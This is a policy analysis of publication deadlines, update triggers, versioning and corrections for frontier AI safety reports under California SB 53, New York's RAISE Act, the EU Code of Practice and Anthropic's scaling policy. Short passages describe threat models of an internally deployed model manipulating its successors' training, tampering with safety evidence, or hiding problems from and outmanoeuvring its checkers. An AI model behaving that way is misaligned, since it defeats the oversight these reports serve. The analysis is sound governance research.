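# When frontier AI safety reports should be published, updated and corrected: proposed rules

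## What frontier safety reports are and how they go out of date

In a frontier safety report, the developer of one of the most capable AI models describes the model's potentially dangerous capabilities, how large the developer judges the risks to be, and which safeguards it has put in place. These reports usually cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Most are titled "system card" or "model card", and developers usually publish them around the time a model becomes available.

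The reports exist largely because developers have promised to act on the findings in them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk unless the developer adds new protections. Nine also contain conditions for halting a release. To apply such a policy, a developer has to determine whether each model has reached a threshold. Outsiders can see that finding and the evidence behind it in the safety report.

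The developer is therefore the first to rely on the assessment, when it decides whether to go ahead. Other people, who know much less than the developer, then use the published version to make their own decisions. Regulators check whether the developer has met its obligations, and businesses decide whether to build on the model and what checks of their own to add. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) observe in *Silent Updates* that regulators, deployers and researchers increasingly treat published evaluations as evidence of how a system behaves. A few readers get more information than the public does. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave the reviewers a private version of its report and a good deal of unpublished data. Everyone else depends on a report written by the company that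 sells the model, and that company decides when to write the report and whether to revise it, except where rules require it to do so.

### The kinds of report

Model cards came before frontier safety reports. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a one-to-two-page record of its intended uses and its test results, broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type. Its two worked examples were a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments. The template had a field for the model's version, so that readers could tell whether they had the latest one and match known bugs to the right one, but it had no field for the version of the card itself.

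A model card describes a model, while a system card also covers the filters and tools around it (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025, *Blueprints of Trust*). Developers don't use the two names consistently. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards and Google mostly publishes model cards, but the contents overlap heavily. The documents are no longer short. Abraham and Bucknall put OpenAI's GPT-5 card at forty pages and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 card at more than two hundred.

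The Model Report comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose working groups were chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. Companies that sign the Code give the report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models, before they put a model on the market. The report must justify in detail why the model's "systemic risks", the EU's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models, are acceptable. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Companies publish only high-level summaries, and only where needed, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is not conclusive proof that a company has complied with the EU's AI Act.

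Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic issues a Risk Report at regular intervals instead of with each model release. The report covers every publicly deployed model, plus internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than any the company has already reported on. In-house specialists draft it, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted text. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that these reports overlap with system cards but assess the overall level of risk as well as describing tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, for instance, bases its case about misaligned models on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

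A Risk Report also has a coverage date, and Anthropic claims the report is complete only as of that date. Anthropic allows itself up to thirty days after the coverage date to publish, so a report can be up to a month out of date when it appears. Anthropic may add information about the days in between, but it doesn't guarantee that this information is complete.

### One model from training to retirement

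Training a model uses enormous amounts of computation to set its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Signatories of the EU Code commit to running light, often automated tests during training, at points they define by elapsed time, computing power used or stage of development. A report published at this stage would describe a model that further training is about to change.

Internal deployment often comes next. The company's staff and automated processes use the model before anyone outside can. Among the risks of this stage, Anthropic's policy highlights the possibility that a model used heavily inside an AI company could manipulate how its successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about their safety. A report at this point would reach readers while the risk was confined to one company, though they could not try the model themselves.

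Release, also called external deployment, makes the model available outside the company. Companies traditionally publish a system card at release, and most legal deadlines are tied to it. But a model may not be released. On 30 November 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep pace. If reports were due only at release, a model would need no report while it was held back, however much the company used it.

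Developers update models after release, and each update is another point at which they could publish a new report or revise the old one. A model can also be retired on different dates on different platforms. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's cloud platform listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Amazon's customers still had a use for the model's safety documentation during that time.

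### What can change after release

Users never deal with bare weights. They deal with a deployed system, and a provider can change its parts separately.

| Part of the system | What it is | How a change can make a report wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training | Further training, or compression to save computing power, can shift both abilities and refusals |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the provider places before each conversation | New wording can change what the model agrees to do |
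| Safety classifiers | Separate models that screen requests and answers | A looser filter lets through what the tested one blocked |
| Routing | Software that chooses which of several models answers a request | Users may get a model that the report does not cover |
| Tools | Search, code execution and other software the model can operate | A model that could only give advice can now act on it |
| Computing budget | The amount of computation allowed for one answer | Longer reasoning can raise scores on tests of dangerous abilities |

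Abraham and Bucknall place the weights in a "model layer" and the other five in a "system layer", and argue that current governance frameworks focus mainly on the model layer while many of the changes happen in the system layer. That seems slightly unfair to the EU Code, which counts both new tools and extra computing power at the time of use as possible grounds for updating a Model Report. But the general point is sound, because a developer can change a system prompt or a filter without changing the model's name or weights.

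Many of these changes are improvements. Anthropic's October 2024 plans for stronger safeguards included regularly retraining its classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's restrictions (Anthropic, 2026). More recently, Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* announced wider safeguards against attempts to break common forms of encryption. A developer that froze its whole system to keep its safety report accurate would leave known weaknesses unfixed. Reports on a well-run system will therefore go out of date, but rules can govern how long they stay that way and whether readers find out.

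### Three ways a report stops being true

One way a safety report goes out of date is that the system changes after the report is published. Whether outsiders notice depends a good deal on how the model is named. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, with an identifier such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a stable name, such as gpt-5, that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under that name in nineteen months. A safety finding about the first release may not hold for the tenth. A silent update is a change that materially affects a deployed system's behaviour and that the provider does not publicly disclose. DeepSeek's updates were not silent, because it recorded them in its public release notes. Customers can avoid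 being switched to a new snapshot by requesting a specific one, but the provider can still change the prompt and filters around it.

Knowledge of a system can also change while the system stays the same. The most common reason is a change in elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing effort that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. A test result depends on both the model and the elicitation method. Suppose a model solves a dangerous task on one attempt in ten. Testers who allow it a single attempt will report a success rate of 10%. Testers who allow ten independent attempts and keep the best, a technique called best-of-N, will see at least one success with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Careful developers can have this problem too. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy, it acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked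 basic techniques, including best-of-N, although it thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low.

A second opinion can also make a report out of date. In November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold by then. This judgement is about the models as they were in July, so later changes to them don't affect it.

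A change in the threshold itself is harder to classify. Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July, and one of the revisions in between changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. An earlier finding that a model fell below the old threshold remains true, but it will mislead a reader who compares it with the current policy, unless the developer named the version it applied.

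The last way a report can go out of date involves only the document itself. Suppose a developer finds a misprint in a system card, a refusal rate of 98% where the test gave 89%, and replaces the file at the same web address without announcing the change. The new text is more accurate, but a regulator who relied on 98% is now citing a figure that the public document no longer contains, and may have trouble showing that it ever did. Outsiders would have just as little evidence if the error had run the other way, or if the developer had removed an awkward passage instead of a misprint. The remedy starts with editions, meaning dated and numbered texts of a report. Developers can also correct errors openly. Abraham and Bucknall mention that xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 explicitly corrected an error in the company's earlier reporting.

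A cure for one of these failures does little for the others. Fresh tests don't help a reader whose copy of the report has silently changed, and a perfect archive of old editions can't reveal that the provider has swapped a classifier. That is why the rules that legislators, researchers and evaluators have proposed or adopted come in five kinds:

- **Deadlines** fix when a report must appear, usually by reference to an event in the model's life such as its release.
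- **Update triggers** are stated conditions that oblige the developer to revise a report, for example a serious incident or a material change in what the model can do.
- **Version links** tie each finding to the snapshot that the developer tested and, in the more demanding proposals, to the system around it.
- **Document history** rules govern the text. They settle whether a report is a living document, which the developer revises in place, or a series of fixed editions, and whether it needs a changelog, a dated list of what changed from one edition to the next.
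- **Corrections** deal with findings that no longer stand. A developer can publish an addendum, a dated supplement that adds to or changes the earlier conclusions without replacing their text. It can also mark a finding as superseded, if the finding was sound but newer evidence has replaced it, or as withdrawn, if nobody should rely on it any longer.

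## Deadlines tied to a model's release

Under a release-day deadline, a developer must publish its report by the time it makes the model available, delaying the release if necessary. The main reason for choosing that day is that other people start being exposed to the model then, as businesses build on it and members of the public ask it for advice. Outside researchers also get their first chance to check the developer's conclusions, which is hard to do if the developer hasn't stated them.

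Even a delay of a few weeks in publishing a safety report can matter, because models are soon replaced. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen) gives release dates of 24 November 2025 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 5 February 2026 for its successor, Opus 4.6, a gap of 73 days. If Anthropic had published the Opus 4.5 report 22 days late, customers would have lacked it for 30% of the time that Opus 4.5 was the newest Opus model.

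A deadline can also restrain a company in a hurry. If it must publish a risk assessment on launch day, its executives have to finish the assessment by then, and they know journalists will read it alongside the launch announcement. How much this restrains them depends on what the report must contain, because a developer can meet a deadline by publishing a thin report. Critics also object that the pressure to publish by launch day produces rushed reports. Timing matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the weights if the report describes a problem.

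### Late and missing reports in 2025

Three launches in early 2025 did much to turn this idea into a demand for binding rules. OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes up what it finds, on 2 February and published its system card 23 days later, on 25 February. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and posted a short model card about 22 days later, around 16 April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model.

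Google's case drew the most criticism, partly because the company called the model its most capable yet. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported on 9 April that no model card had appeared, a week after a Google DeepMind spokesperson first told them that one was "forthcoming". The spokesperson also said the company had tested the model before releasing it. If so, the delay was in writing or approving the document, and a release-day deadline would have required some editing time from Google but no extra testing.

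Google had already promised to publish such reports for major releases more powerful than the state of the art, in commitments it signed at the White House in July 2023. It made similar pledges through the G7 in October 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The White House wording that Nolan and Kahn quote lists what a report should contain, including dangerous-capability evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, but sets no deadline. A company whose report was three weeks overdue could therefore claim that it was still honoring its commitment. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told the reporters that if developers kept failing to meet such commitments, lawmakers would have to enforce clear transparency requirements.

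### What the adopted rules require on the day

California was the first state to enact such a deadline. Its law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The law's text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires a developer to publish a "transparency report" on its website "before, or concurrently with" the release of any new frontier model. The same duty applies when the developer deploys a "substantially modified" version of an older model. A system card counts as the report if it contains the required information.

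New York's RAISE Act has the same timing clause. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | In force | Who receives the report | Required by release | Maximum penalty |
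|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | The public | Basic facts about the model; from large developers, also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The public | The same | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU Code of Practice | 2025, for companies that sign | The AI Office | The full Model Report, or an interim one if the Office accepts a delay | None in the Code itself; the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

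Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law has the same "before or concurrently" duty and adds independent audits. Lawyers disagree about when it starts to apply. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start of large developers' publication duties.

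California and New York both define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates. A smaller developer of a frontier model has to publish only its website address, a way to contact it, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use, none of which concerns risk. A start-up with revenue of $400 million could put the weights of a very powerful model online and meet the deadline without publishing anything about biological weapons or cyberattacks. It would have counted as large under an earlier version of the Californian bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists raising the threshold from $100 million to $500 million among the concessions to the bill's opponents.

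Another concession cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to the current $1 million. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) describes this as a limit per violation that the state's Attorney General can enforce. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about seventeen and a half hours. If it expected to gain more than a day's revenue by launching early, it would still gain after paying the maximum, though it would also have to explain itself in public. New York's maximum of $3 million for repeat violations applies only to large developers and is still only about two days' revenue for a company of that size.

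New York's penalty for a late safety report does not grow with each day of delay, although the Attorney General can ask for more when a violation is severe. The same act sets a penalty of $1,000 a day, but it applies to developers that fail to file a separate statement of their owners and contact details.

Federal action has so far focused more on giving the government early access to models than on publication. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary 30-day review of new models, but officials have no authority under it to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* explains that the order asks companies to share previews before public release. The administration completed the framework for these reviews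 in August, but in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House hadn't released it.

Congress could also remove the state deadlines. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. If Congress overrode the release-day clauses without setting its own publication date, publication would again depend on developers' voluntary promises.

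### The EU's fifteen business days

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release the model, and allows redactions only where national security law requires them. But a signatory that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report without delay.

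If a company places a model on the market on Monday 11 January 2027, the first business day after that is Tuesday, the fifth is the following Monday, and the fifteenth is Monday 1 February. Holidays aside, the full report can arrive 21 days after the model. Google and OpenAI took only one or two days longer in 2025, so the EU now permits nearly the same delay that critics treated as a broken promise.

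The important difference is that the AI Office gets an interim report in the meantime. Under Measure 7.2, that report must contain the company's case that the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that case would fail, and the safety margins. It must also explain how the company decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

Measure 7.5 also requires the report to cover anything about the model that materially changes the wider risk landscape. The Code's examples include a new architecture that greatly improves capabilities, and written reasoning that is harder for people to follow than before.

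Most of the evidence can wait for the full report, including the test results, the description of how testers elicited the model's abilities, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, the details of the safeguards and any reports by outside evaluators. The Office may therefore have the company's argument for three weeks without the means to check it. The delay matters less because signatories must complete the full risk assessment before they place the model on the market, whether or not they use the grace period. A company that asks for 15 days should need them only to write up tests it has already run, though the Office would have to take its word that it had run them.

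The Office also receives the company's general safety framework before release. Signatories must settle the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, then give the Office access to it within five business days. In the example, the company would settle the framework by 28 December and deliver it by 4 January, a week before release. The framework sets out what level of risk the company will accept, so officials can at least compare the interim justification with a standard the company fixed in advance.

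### The record in 2026

It is harder than it should be to tell how well the main developers met these deadlines in 2026. SB 53 requires a report to state the model's release date but not the report's own publication date, so readers can't always work out the delay from the report. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, comes closest to a general scorecard. For information sharing, its expert panel gave Anthropic a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+, and DeepSeek and Mistral a D−. But none of the index's 37 indicators measures the time between a release and its report, so a good grade is evidence of general openness and only weak evidence that a developer's reports were on time.

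An early dispute under SB 53 was about whether OpenAI had followed its own safety plan, so publishing a report on time would not have settled it. In February, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of breaking the law with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that SB 53 requires very little of developers: they must adopt a safety plan of their choice, be honest about it and not violate it. The Attorney General's office replied that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

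### Previews, partial releases and models that are "not frontier"

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro under the label "experimental". The label would make little difference under SB 53, which counts a model as deployed once the developer lets outsiders use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. The law makes an exception for access whose "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model, and a developer might argue that a public preview exists to collect feedback. That argument seems weak for a product that anyone can use for ordinary work, but it would be stronger for a preview with a few hundred users. The label would also make little difference under the EU's AI Act, since a company can place a model on the market without charging for it.

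Release deadlines are harder to apply when access is staged. A developer might give a model to fifty vetted companies in March and to everyone in June. If the companies use it for their own work, the Californian deadline falls in March. The companies benefit from an early report, but the developer will naturally write it with fifty vetted users in mind. Opening the same model to everyone in June doesn't in itself count as deploying a new model, so SB 53 may not require a second report, even though the risk of misuse has grown. A staged release like this is realistic. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic's Mythos system could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, and that Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public in June 2026. A successor model needs its own report, but SB 53 might not require one if a developer simply removed the access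 restrictions from an unchanged model.

Deep Research illustrates the problem of new products. OpenAI built it on an unreleased version of its o3 model, so under today's rules it could have counted as the first deployment of a new model. A company that connects a browser to a model it released last year has a better case for publishing nothing, because the model isn't new or obviously modified, even though the browser may change what users can do with it. How much modification should count is a question about updates, which SB 53 leaves large developers to answer in their own safety frameworks.

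A developer can also claim, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, that its model isn't a frontier model. SB 53 replaces that judgement with a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, and later training counts towards the total. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve it, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the improved version is a frontier model, although neither round of training would have reached the threshold alone. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that the EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵. A model between the two thresholds may therefore need a report in the EU but not in California.

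A fixed number is much better than a label that the developer chooses, but it has two weaknesses. First, a developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which is called distillation. The definition in SB 53 does not explicitly count the computation used for the large model, so the small one could fall below the threshold and still be very capable. Second, outsiders usually can't check the number. OpenAI, for example, has not published the figure for GPT-4.1. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions, and it has to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

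### Models that nobody can recall

When a developer hosts its own model, a late report can still help because the company can add filters or withdraw the model. Governments can also intervene. The Future of Life Institute notes that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. A similar order against an open-weight model could stop the developer from distributing it further, but it couldn't delete the copies on other people's computers. Those people can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Chae and colleagues observe that open-weight developers often have no practical way to monitor, detect or remedy what others do with their models.

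A report published after an open-weight release can still warn users and help defenders prepare, but it can't inform the decision to release, which nobody can reverse. The case for reporting before release is therefore much stronger than for hosted models. Yet neither California nor New York requires open-weight developers to publish earlier than others. Their definition of deployment, which mentions copying and modification, covers downloadable weights, and the developer can post the report and the weights together. The clause that creates the EU's grace period doesn't exclude open-weight models either, so the AI Office could receive the test results three weeks after the weights had spread. The Office can refuse a delay if it doubts the company's good faith, but a company can act in good faith and still be wrong about its model. It would make more sense to deny the grace period to open-weight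 releases.

Current practice does not suggest that developers will fill the gap voluntarily. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models, as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had some kind of model card, but only 376 (75.2% of the 500) had fields specifically about safety. Many of the safety sections contained only general warnings that the model might produce harmful content, and didn't describe the tests or the conditions under which safeguards failed. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the cards covered. These figures suggest that demand from users won't produce good reports by itself, though they don't measure compliance with SB 53, because few of these models are likely to be near the frontier.

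### Whether "concurrently" leaves time to read

A developer can comply with California's rule by publishing its system card at the same time as its model, but this leaves outsiders no time to read the card before people start using the model. At two minutes a page, a 200-page card takes close to seven hours to read, and checking a claim about biological weapons takes far longer. This may be tolerable for hosted models, since critics can start reading at once and the company can still respond. With open-weight models, public scrutiny begins only after the weights are released, which can't be undone.

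The obvious remedy is a fixed lead time, such as requiring the report to appear 14 days before the model. The dates that miclchen collected give some idea of the resulting delay, though miclchen compiled them with an AI model and only spot-checked them, and they cover only cases where someone disclosed the length of access. METR gave OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. If the report had to include those results and then stand for 14 days, OpenAI could not have released the model until 15 August, eight days later than it did.

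Other launches would have slipped further. The UK AI Security Institute began testing Claude Opus 4.5 on 13 November 2025 and tested it for eight days, which left three or four days before the release on the 24th. For Opus 4.6 it had three working days in total. Another tester, Apollo Research, declined to formally assess that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. The EU Code, by contrast, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A developer that gave outside testers four weeks and then gave the public two weeks to read the safety report would need about six weeks between nearly finishing a model and releasing it.

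The delay is a real drawback, though a smaller one than it may appear. If a company can work on its next model while it waits, a fixed lead time delays each release without making releases less frequent. Customers would be using models two weeks older than they could have been. The delay would do more harm to a company whose rivals did not have to wait, since they could read about its new model and launch their own first. Developers also keep changing models until shortly before release. A developer that fixed a serious flaw in the last week would have to either release a model that differed from its report or start the 14 days again, so a badly designed rule could discourage the fix.

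A less burdensome version would reverse the order of the EU's grace period. Some days before release, the developer would publish its main argument, including why it considers the risk acceptable and what would change its mind. It would publish the full results on the day of release. Companies in the voluntary federal review will already be showing their models to officials before launch, and they could publish the early document during those 30 days with little or no further delay. For open-weight models, which can't be withdrawn once released, developers would have to publish the full report early too.

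## Reports on a fixed schedule and reports on unreleased models

Publishing part of a report before release would give outsiders time to read it, but would also add to the work a company has to finish before launch. Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues in *Attaching requirements to model releases has…* (2025) that a launch is a bad time to do this work, and would rather have companies report at regular intervals, ideally every quarter.

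### The case against waiting for a release

Launches are already complicated and usually rushed. Greenblatt predicts that if a report can delay a launch, companies will press staff to finish it on time with little regard for quality, and will waste safety researchers' time. The short testing periods before recent launches, such as the UK AI Security Institute's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, make this believable. A quarterly report wouldn't delay a launch, so the company would have less reason to rush it, but also less reason to finish it, since it could keep selling its models while the report was late.

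A fixed schedule can also cause rushed work. Anthropic's first safety policy required a round of tests every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its latest round had finished three days late because the teams were improving their elicitation, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing. According to the policy's changelog, the three-month interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. A quarterly report need not repeat every test, but Anthropic's experience with testing suggests that short intervals cause part of the problem that Greenblatt blames on launches.

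Greenblatt also thinks most of the risk from AI probably comes from internal deployment, when thieves could already steal the weights. A report published on release day therefore arrives after much of the exposure to these risks has begun. Rules tied to release could also encourage people inside AI companies to treat everything before release as safe.

How convincing this argument is depends on the type of harm. Release matters a great deal if the worry is that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, because it extends access from a limited group of employees to a huge number of strangers. But if the worry is that a model will sabotage safety research or greatly speed up the development of its successors, the most important uses are inside the company and may never involve a customer.

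Some models are never released. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was using an unreleased system called Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company had no plans to release it, and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. A deadline tied to release would never have applied to Model 2. Outsiders learned about it from Anthropic's scheduled Risk Report. Anthropic's pause on general releases, which Eadicicco reported in November, makes this gap in release-day rules more important.

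A scheduled report can also cover failures largely unrelated to any particular launch. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such failure from the same Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters that should have stopped models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on the contractors' chats. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during those eleven months. A system card mainly describes a new model and the safeguards planned for its users, so it could easily omit a lapse in the company's own operations.

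### Quarterly reports and their costs

Greenblatt suggests replacing the release deadline with either quarterly reports or reports due within a set period after each release, such as a month. Greenblatt prefers quarterly reports, but thinks either option would be substantially better than making the report a condition of release.

Neither option would automatically cover unreleased models, so Greenblatt would also require the next quarterly report to cover any internal model that was clearly more capable than the company's public ones and that the company had used for longer than some fixed period. Legislators could limit this requirement to models above a certain level of ability. They could also let companies delay the disclosure, which would give companies time to decide what to disclose and make them less likely to leak a coming product. Greenblatt thinks a delay of a few months would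 probably be acceptable unless AI progress had sped up massively.

Together, these allowances can delay disclosure of a model for more than six months. Suppose reports are due on 1 January, 1 April, 1 July and 1 October, and the duty applies after one month of internal use. A company that starts using a powerful model on 15 March can leave it out of the April report, because staff have had it for only 17 days. The model belongs in the July report, but a three-month delay would move disclosure to 1 October, 200 days after the company began using the model.

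Requiring a report before internal use would close this gap, but Greenblatt opposes that for now because it would make the rush worse and companies would resist describing models they hadn't launched. The rule would also be hard to write, because companies train and deploy models internally in increasingly complex ways and it may not be obvious when internal use begins.

Under periodic reporting, customers may have to use a new model for weeks before they can read about it. A quarter lasts about 91 days, so if a company releases a model at a random point in the quarter, customers wait about 45 days on average for the next report. Opus 4.5 was the newest Opus model for 73 days, and an average wait would have taken up 62% of that time. If Anthropic had released it just after a quarterly report, its successor could have come out before the report that covered it. Under Greenblatt's one-month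 alternative, the wait would have been at most 41% of the 73 days.

While they wait, readers have to judge the new model by an older one's results. Greenblatt concedes that this is reasonable only if progress is fairly slow and continuous and the company's safeguards have some margin. The safeguards should be strong enough for any model the company has a reasonable chance of training in the next several months, ideally six. If progress sped up greatly, for example because AI systems automated AI research, no feasible margin would be large enough and companies would need to report more often.

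It is also hard to tell how much margin a company has. Anthropic's original policy called for tests that could detect danger well before a model became dangerous, with a sixfold allowance for further scaling. In 2024 the company dropped this requirement because its techniques couldn't support such predictions with confidence. Measurement had not become easier by August 2026. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements in its models. A company relying on those tests could believe it had a large margin when it had none left.

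### Could release deadlines keep models hidden?

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post on the blog AI Futures Notes, argues that duties tied to release could increase risk. If a rule makes releasing a model slower or more expensive but doesn't cover internal use, a company may keep its best models internal for longer. The gap between what the company's models can do and what the public knows about them would then grow.

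The reasoning depends on a scenario in which a catastrophe might happen because a company uses a model with dangerous goals to build a more capable one, and those goals influence the second model's. Checks on the second model's release may come too late, since that model might be able to hide the problem or outmanoeuvre the people checking it. Delaying public release also gives the public less experience of what AI can do and fewer outside researchers the chance to study it. The post therefore tentatively recommends that nobody delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use.

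The post's main example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic first used internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released publicly four months later. The post lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among the measures that have delayed or could delay public releases. It says, with little confidence, that such policies may do more harm than good.

The post acknowledges the two main objections. Holding a model back probably reduces the short-term risk of criminal misuse. Releasing it lets rival developers use it in their own AI research, which could speed up the whole field and is, according to the post, plausibly the biggest drawback of public release.

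Existing reporting rules probably contribute little to the gap. Anthropic chose to hold Mythos back, and the other actual delays in the post came from direct government restrictions on particular models. SB 53 lets a company publish its report on the day of release, and the largest developers were already writing system cards. The argument is stronger against a stricter rule, such as a mandatory six-week wait for outside testing and public reading.

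The argument also supports reporting on internal models. If a company must disclose a powerful model whether or not the model is released, it cannot avoid disclosure by keeping the model private. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests in a footnote that companies should release models that are close to automating AI research before using them for that purpose internally. That would be a far larger change than a reporting rule, and it would be dangerous if the models could also help with serious attacks.

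### Anthropic's working version

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the most detailed public schedule of this kind. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It introduced the coverage date, with its 30-day limit, so that it could write a more thorough report without having to add last-minute developments.

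Anthropic has used most of the time it allows itself. It published the first Risk Report under this system in February 2026. The next had a coverage date of 15 July and appeared 30 days later, on 14 August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed "quite a while". For example, Anthropic's guarantee of completeness didn't cover Claude Opus 5, because the model came out after the coverage date.

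A Risk Report covers an internal model only if the model's added risk comes from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings or from automating research. At a minimum, it covers any internal model that the company is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

In each report, Anthropic must also describe noteworthy cases in which its safeguards changed or departed from what the last report described. If it began using an in-scope model internally between reports, it must explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. A company that treated each release separately might never have to report any of this.

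Two further duties apply between scheduled reports:

- When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks.
- When it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

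The second duty leaves out chemical and biological weapons, presumably because far fewer people can use an internal model. Anthropic's separate risk report on Claude Mythos Preview is an example of an analysis of one model. It examines whether the model might take autonomous actions that later lead to significant harm.

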